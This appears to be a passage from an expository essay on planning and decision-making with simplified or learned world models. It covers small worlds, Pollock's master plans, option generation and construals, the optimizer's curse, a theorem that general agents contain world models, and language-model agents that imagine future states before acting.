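where the sum runs over the worlds in C. Expected utility is then the same sum as before, with some of its terms grouped together. For example, the parcel robot can leave the weather out of its model if it rates the route through the yard at its average of 72.

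The average utility of a group of outcomes has to depend on the act. Suppose the robot's model has only two outcomes, "delivered" and "stuck at a locked door", and gives every delivery the same utility *v*. Pushing the door is then worth 0.7*v* + 0.3 × 20 and going round is worth *v*, so the robot goes round whenever *v* is above 20. In the full model, pushing is better, because it is worth 76 and going round is worth 72. The coarse model leads to the wrong choice because it doesn't record that parcels delivered through the door are dry and on time. It gives the right answer if a delivery is worth 100 after pushing and 72 after going round.

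In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) notes that how one divides up the possibilities can affect the value of an act in Savage's decision theory, but never in Jeffrey's. Savage gives each outcome one utility regardless of the act that produces it, so outcomes must be distinguished finely enough from the start.

A planner that uses a rule other than averaging can choose wrongly even when its averages are correct. If a parcel soaked in the yard were worth 10 instead of 40, a maximin planner with the full model would push the door, because the worst result of pushing is worth 20. With the weather averaged out, going round would seem to be worth 66 for certain, so the planner would go round.

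A planner also can't merge its own options as safely as it merges outcomes. Aronowitz describes Hamza, who wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He considers only whether to buy single or double panes, although a visible coating matters much more. Suppose a coated window kills one bird a year and an uncoated one kills ten, and that 20% of double-pane windows and 10% of single-pane ones are coated. Double panes then kill 8.2 birds a year on average and single panes 9.1, so he orders double panes. His averages are right, but they treat the coating as a matter of chance, when he could have asked for a coated window and expected one death a year.

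Checking that a small world is adequate seems to require the larger model that the planner was trying to avoid. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which an agent whose awareness grows over time has a model that is good enough for a given decision. Theories that don't use probabilities face the same difficulty. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, responds to psychologists who think that people decide by means of narratives. He objects that they reject probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world while praising their own theory for how it handles small worlds.

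### A plan that is always beaten

Pollock argues that even a planner that has rated its plans correctly can't simply adopt the best one, because usually no single plan is best. He gives the example of an office robot that has to deliver one copy of a document to either of two offices.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 8 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery | 13 |
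| Deliver to office 1, then recharge the battery | 15 |

The third plan is better than the first, and the fourth is better than the third. The robot could then add another errand to the third plan to make it better than the fourth, and so on. If it may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher value, it will never adopt one.

Pollock argues against forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands. In his example, a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once could damage the springs, so two trips are better. The plan to make two trips combines two plans with separate goals, so the ban would rule it out.

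A *universal plan*, which covers everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence, can't be extended in this way, but no realistic agent could construct one. To show how quickly the problem grows, Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes an arm try to remove that block. Each removed block earns $100. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent has 300 chances to press a button, and between them it can pay $1 to look at the table. People quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. Written as a POMDP, the problem has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ reachable belief states, and none of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve it.

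He proposes that an agent should instead keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and keep improving it. If M is the master plan and MΔC is the plan after a change C, then the value of the change is

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

and the agent should make the change if this is positive. A change can remove old plans as well as add new ones. A truck that finds cheaper fuel, for example, should drop its plan to go to the first station when it adopts the plan to go to the second. Unlike an agent that stops at the first plan above some fixed standard, Pollock's agent always remains ready to replace a good plan with a better one.

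One reply is that the office example compares plans of different lengths. The robot can recharge after either delivery, so we should compare the best continuation of each, and office 1 is then better, 15 to 13. An agent with finitely many actions and a fixed number of steps has finitely many policies, so at least one must be best, even if nobody can find it. The block problem has a best plan that people find without listing the alternatives. These points weaken Pollock's claim that optimality makes no sense outside toy problems, though he can still deny that there is a best plan for an agent with no limit on its options or its reasoning.

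His practical conclusion still holds, because an agent can't decide when to stop thinking by using a standard that nobody can apply. But his own rule doesn't settle when to stop either. Suppose the truck finds a non-refundable booking that improves its master plan by 5, and with another minute's thought it would find an incompatible one worth 50. The rule allows the truck to adopt the first booking, and if it pays immediately, it can no longer switch to the second.

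### What comes to mind

People have to think of options before they can compare them. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) remarks that this isn't like listing everything one could do, such as buying seven cans of tomatoes or eight, and suggests that people may evaluate options while they generate them. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, replied that this account explains what option generation is but not how it happens, and called for computational models that experiments could test.

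Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips, Karen Huang and Fiery Cushman reported such experiments in 2021. In nine studies with 3,972 people in the United States, they separated how valuable an option had been in the past from how useful it was for the present task. Options with high past value came to mind more readily, even when that value was irrelevant to the task. People then worked out which of those few options suited the task best.

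This saves effort, since stored values are easy to look up and options that usually work are often worth considering. But a person who thinks this way may overlook an option that is usually bad and happens to be ideal today, however carefully she compares the options she has thought of.

People also simplify the situation they act in. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Mark Ho and colleagues asked participants to find their way through mazes. The black walls in the centre stayed the same, but the start, the goal and the blue obstacles changed on every trial. Participants could see the whole maze, so any simplification was their own doing. In one of two memory tests afterwards, they picked which of two obstacles had been in the maze and rated their confidence.

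Ho and colleagues call a simplified model of the task a *construal*. As Aronowitz sets out their account, the value of a construal *c* is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the value in the real maze of the policy that the person would plan using *c*, and C(c) is the cost of thinking with it. Suppose each obstacle costs 1 to represent and each step costs 1. If overlooking an obstacle would send the person into a dead end and add four steps, she should represent it. She should leave out a large obstacle in a far corner, because ignoring it wouldn't change her route.

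The experiments supported this account. People tended to remember the obstacles that are worth representing according to the formula and to ignore the others. It is less clear how they find a good construal. Calculating U(π_c) for every possible construal would require evaluating many plans in the full maze, which is more work than solving the maze once. People presumably rely on shortcuts, and the formula roughly describes the construals those shortcuts produce.

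### Values in the choice of categories

Aronowitz imagines three robots in the same hedge maze, each with a goal that determines which details it has to represent. The robot that trims the hedges has to represent their height, the one that looks for the exit needs only a floor plan, and the one that clears the paths has to represent the weight of the objects in its way. We could guess each robot's goal from its *state space*, the set of states and actions it plans with. But the designer chose each state space to suit the goal, so it merely reflects what the robot values.

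Aronowitz argues that human state spaces can preserve values as well as reflect them. For example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks which of the two to have. If she asked whether she wanted spicy food instead, she would choose a different lunch. According to Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former way of life, because its values survive in how she divides up her options.

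Aronowitz argues that people's state spaces contain information about what matters to them that we couldn't work out from their present explicit values. This information has causes we can understand, such as a person's past or culture. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched a video and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Changing one's categories takes effort, so it can be reasonable to let them lag behind one's explicit values.

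If Aronowitz is right, an agent whose categories don't fit its goals needn't always change the categories. For example, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he picks up his brother's habit of noticing them when he makes plans. Aronowitz thinks this habit gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, but is unsure whether readers will find this intuitive.

The evidence shows that people's categories have sources other than their present goals, but not that those sources are values. French speakers presumably don't care more than German speakers do about whether someone turns a corner, and Masha's question about lunch may be only a habit. A better test of whether it reflects a value would be whether she feels any loss when someone persuades her to plan differently. Even if a state space isn't itself a way of valuing, it limits which values can affect a choice. Hamza's concern for birds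 can't lead him to choose a coated window while he is considering only single and double panes.

### Errors in a learned model

An agent can also learn its world model from data instead of starting with a designer's list of states and rules. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes three levels of ability. A predictor forecasts one step, a simulator chains forecasts to compare courses of action, and an evolver revises its model when its predictions fail.

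When a planner chains forecasts, errors also carry over from one to the next, because each forecast after the first starts from a state the model predicted. If a model of a moving robot adds a new error of 1 millimetre in the same direction at every step, the total error depends on how the motion changes the error already there.

| Effect of each step on the existing error | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
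|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 20% | 4.5 mm | 5 mm |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10 mm | 30 mm |
| Increases it by 20% | 26 mm | 1,180 mm |

A robot that follows a wall may be in the first row, because the wall keeps correcting its course. A robot that balances a pole is more likely to be in the last row. In either case, the planner can limit the damage by carrying out only the first few actions, observing the result and planning again.

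Searching for the best plan creates another problem, because a plan can get a high rating by being good or by being overrated. Suppose a planner correctly rates one familiar plan at 60. It also considers some unfamiliar plans, each worth 50. Its model rates 90% of these correctly, overrates 5% by 30 and underrates 5% by 30, so its errors cancel on average. The planner chooses the plan with the highest rating.

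| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance that it picks an overrated plan | Average value it expects | Average value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 68.0 | 56.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 79.9 | 50.1 |

As the planner searches more plans, it expects a better result from the one it chooses but gets a worse one. If each plan independently has a 5% chance of being overrated, the chance of finding at least one overrated plan among *n* is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the planner prefers any plan rated at 80 to the familiar one. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006.

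More search would help if enough of the high ratings were accurate. If another 5% of the unfamiliar plans were really worth 80, a plan rated at 80 would be worth 65 on average, and the planner should prefer it to the familiar one. So a planner should adjust a plan's rating according to how often similar ratings have been right. This is hardest for plans that differ most from anything it has tried.

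### A model inside the agent

Some agents learn which actions to take without being given an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can fully observe the state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. (The high-security door breaks the last condition, since it can jam permanently.) The agent's policy maps a goal and the history so far to a single action. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps the agent must complete in sequence, and a goal may offer a choice between two such sequences. The agent has *failure rate* δ if its chance of achieving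 each goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose we want to know how likely a robot is to open a stiff door when it pushes. We choose a number *r* and give the robot the goal of pushing the door on ten separate occasions and either having it open at most *r* times or having it open more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one of these alternatives, and its actions show which. An ideal robot picks the more likely one. If each push opens the door with probability 0.7, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65 but more than seven times with probability only 0.38, so the robot picks "more" when *r* is 6 and "at most" when *r* is 7. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70.

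We can repeat this for every state, action and possible result, using only the agent's choices. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.7 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.02 at the greater depth. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the bound for a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 is almost 0.005. That is about five times P, so the agent need not have learned much about such events.

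The theorem does not cover agents that only ever have to reach a goal on their next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing opens the door with probability 0.7 and pulling the handle opens it with probability 0.4, the agent pushes, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Goals with repeated trials are different because they make the agent's choice depend on how large a probability is.

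They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the policy of an agent this competent must contain some information about how its environment works. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, because an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Nor does it contradict Levine's point that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone, because here we choose the goal.

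Two papers from 2026 relax the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to partly hidden environments and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume the environment can be restarted, so tests can be repeated from the same history. They recover a model of what the agent will observe and find that imperfect restarts add only a small, bounded error.

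### Imagining before acting

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents an explicit world model. This is a language model trained on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, and it predicts in words the state that follows an action. Before acting, the agent chooses how many steps to look ahead and uses the world model to imagine a future of that length. It then looks for problems in that future and decides what to do. Liu and colleagues let the agent vary the number of steps because looking too few steps ahead can miss later consequences, while looking too many ahead can amplify the model's errors and waste computation.

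One version of the agent receives no further training. Liu and colleagues train the other to act and to choose how far to look ahead, with a small penalty for each imagined step. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in simulated household chores (ALFWorld), types of science experiment excluded from training (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

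| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and acting in turn, no simulation | 17.1 | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| Tree search with the agent's own language model as world model | 27.9 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, agent not trained | 35.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| Training on expert demonstrations | 67.9 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Training with a separate model of task knowledge | 76.4 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
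| Training that includes predicting the next state | 82.8 | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, agent trained | 85.1 | 58.9 | 60.2 |

Looking ahead roughly doubles the untrained agent's success at household chores. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the imagined futures, because the agent's language model is the same in the first three rows. But their world model had learned from expert demonstrations, which the agents in the first two rows lacked, so some of the gain may come from that extra knowledge.

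Among the trained agents, the lead over the best alternative is small. Most of the ALFWorld percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 140, so the lead there is probably about three tasks. The agent trained to predict the next state does almost as well, even though it doesn't generate any futures when it acts. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning how the environment works, and an agent can use that knowledge with or without explicit simulation.

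### Learning from interventions

A planner whose model is wrong can sometimes correct it by acting and observing the result. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) analyses an agent that is unsure which of several causal models is true. In each period, the agent sets some variables, observes others and updates its beliefs. Causal models that made the observation more likely gain probability, as states do in the tiger problem.

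This kind of updating fails if every model the agent believes possible gives the observation probability zero. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a British governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escape, and the number of cobras rises, which nothing in the governor's model can explain. To handle such cases, Halpern and colleagues give the agent a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what it would believe given any set of models, including sets to which it now gives probability zero. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how it would react to such a surprise.

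Other mistakes never produce a surprise. In Halpern and colleagues' second example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe the sun wouldn't rise without it. The sun rises every day, as they expect. The researchers call this a *steady state*. The agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and its beliefs can explain the result, so it has no reason to change its actions or its beliefs.

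A planner that has some doubt about its model may still never test it. Suppose the tribe gives a probability of 0.99 to the ritual being necessary and 0.01 to the sun rising anyway. Both models predict with certainty that the sun will rise after the ritual, so repeating the ritual never changes these probabilities. Skipping it once would settle the question. But if the ritual counts as a loss of 1 and a day without sun as a loss of 1,000, skipping the ritual has an expected net loss of 989. In return, the tribe has a 0.01 probability of learning that the ritual is unnecessary, which would let it avoid a loss of 1 on every later morning. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only if the tribe cares equally about at least the next 98,900 mornings, or about 270 years.
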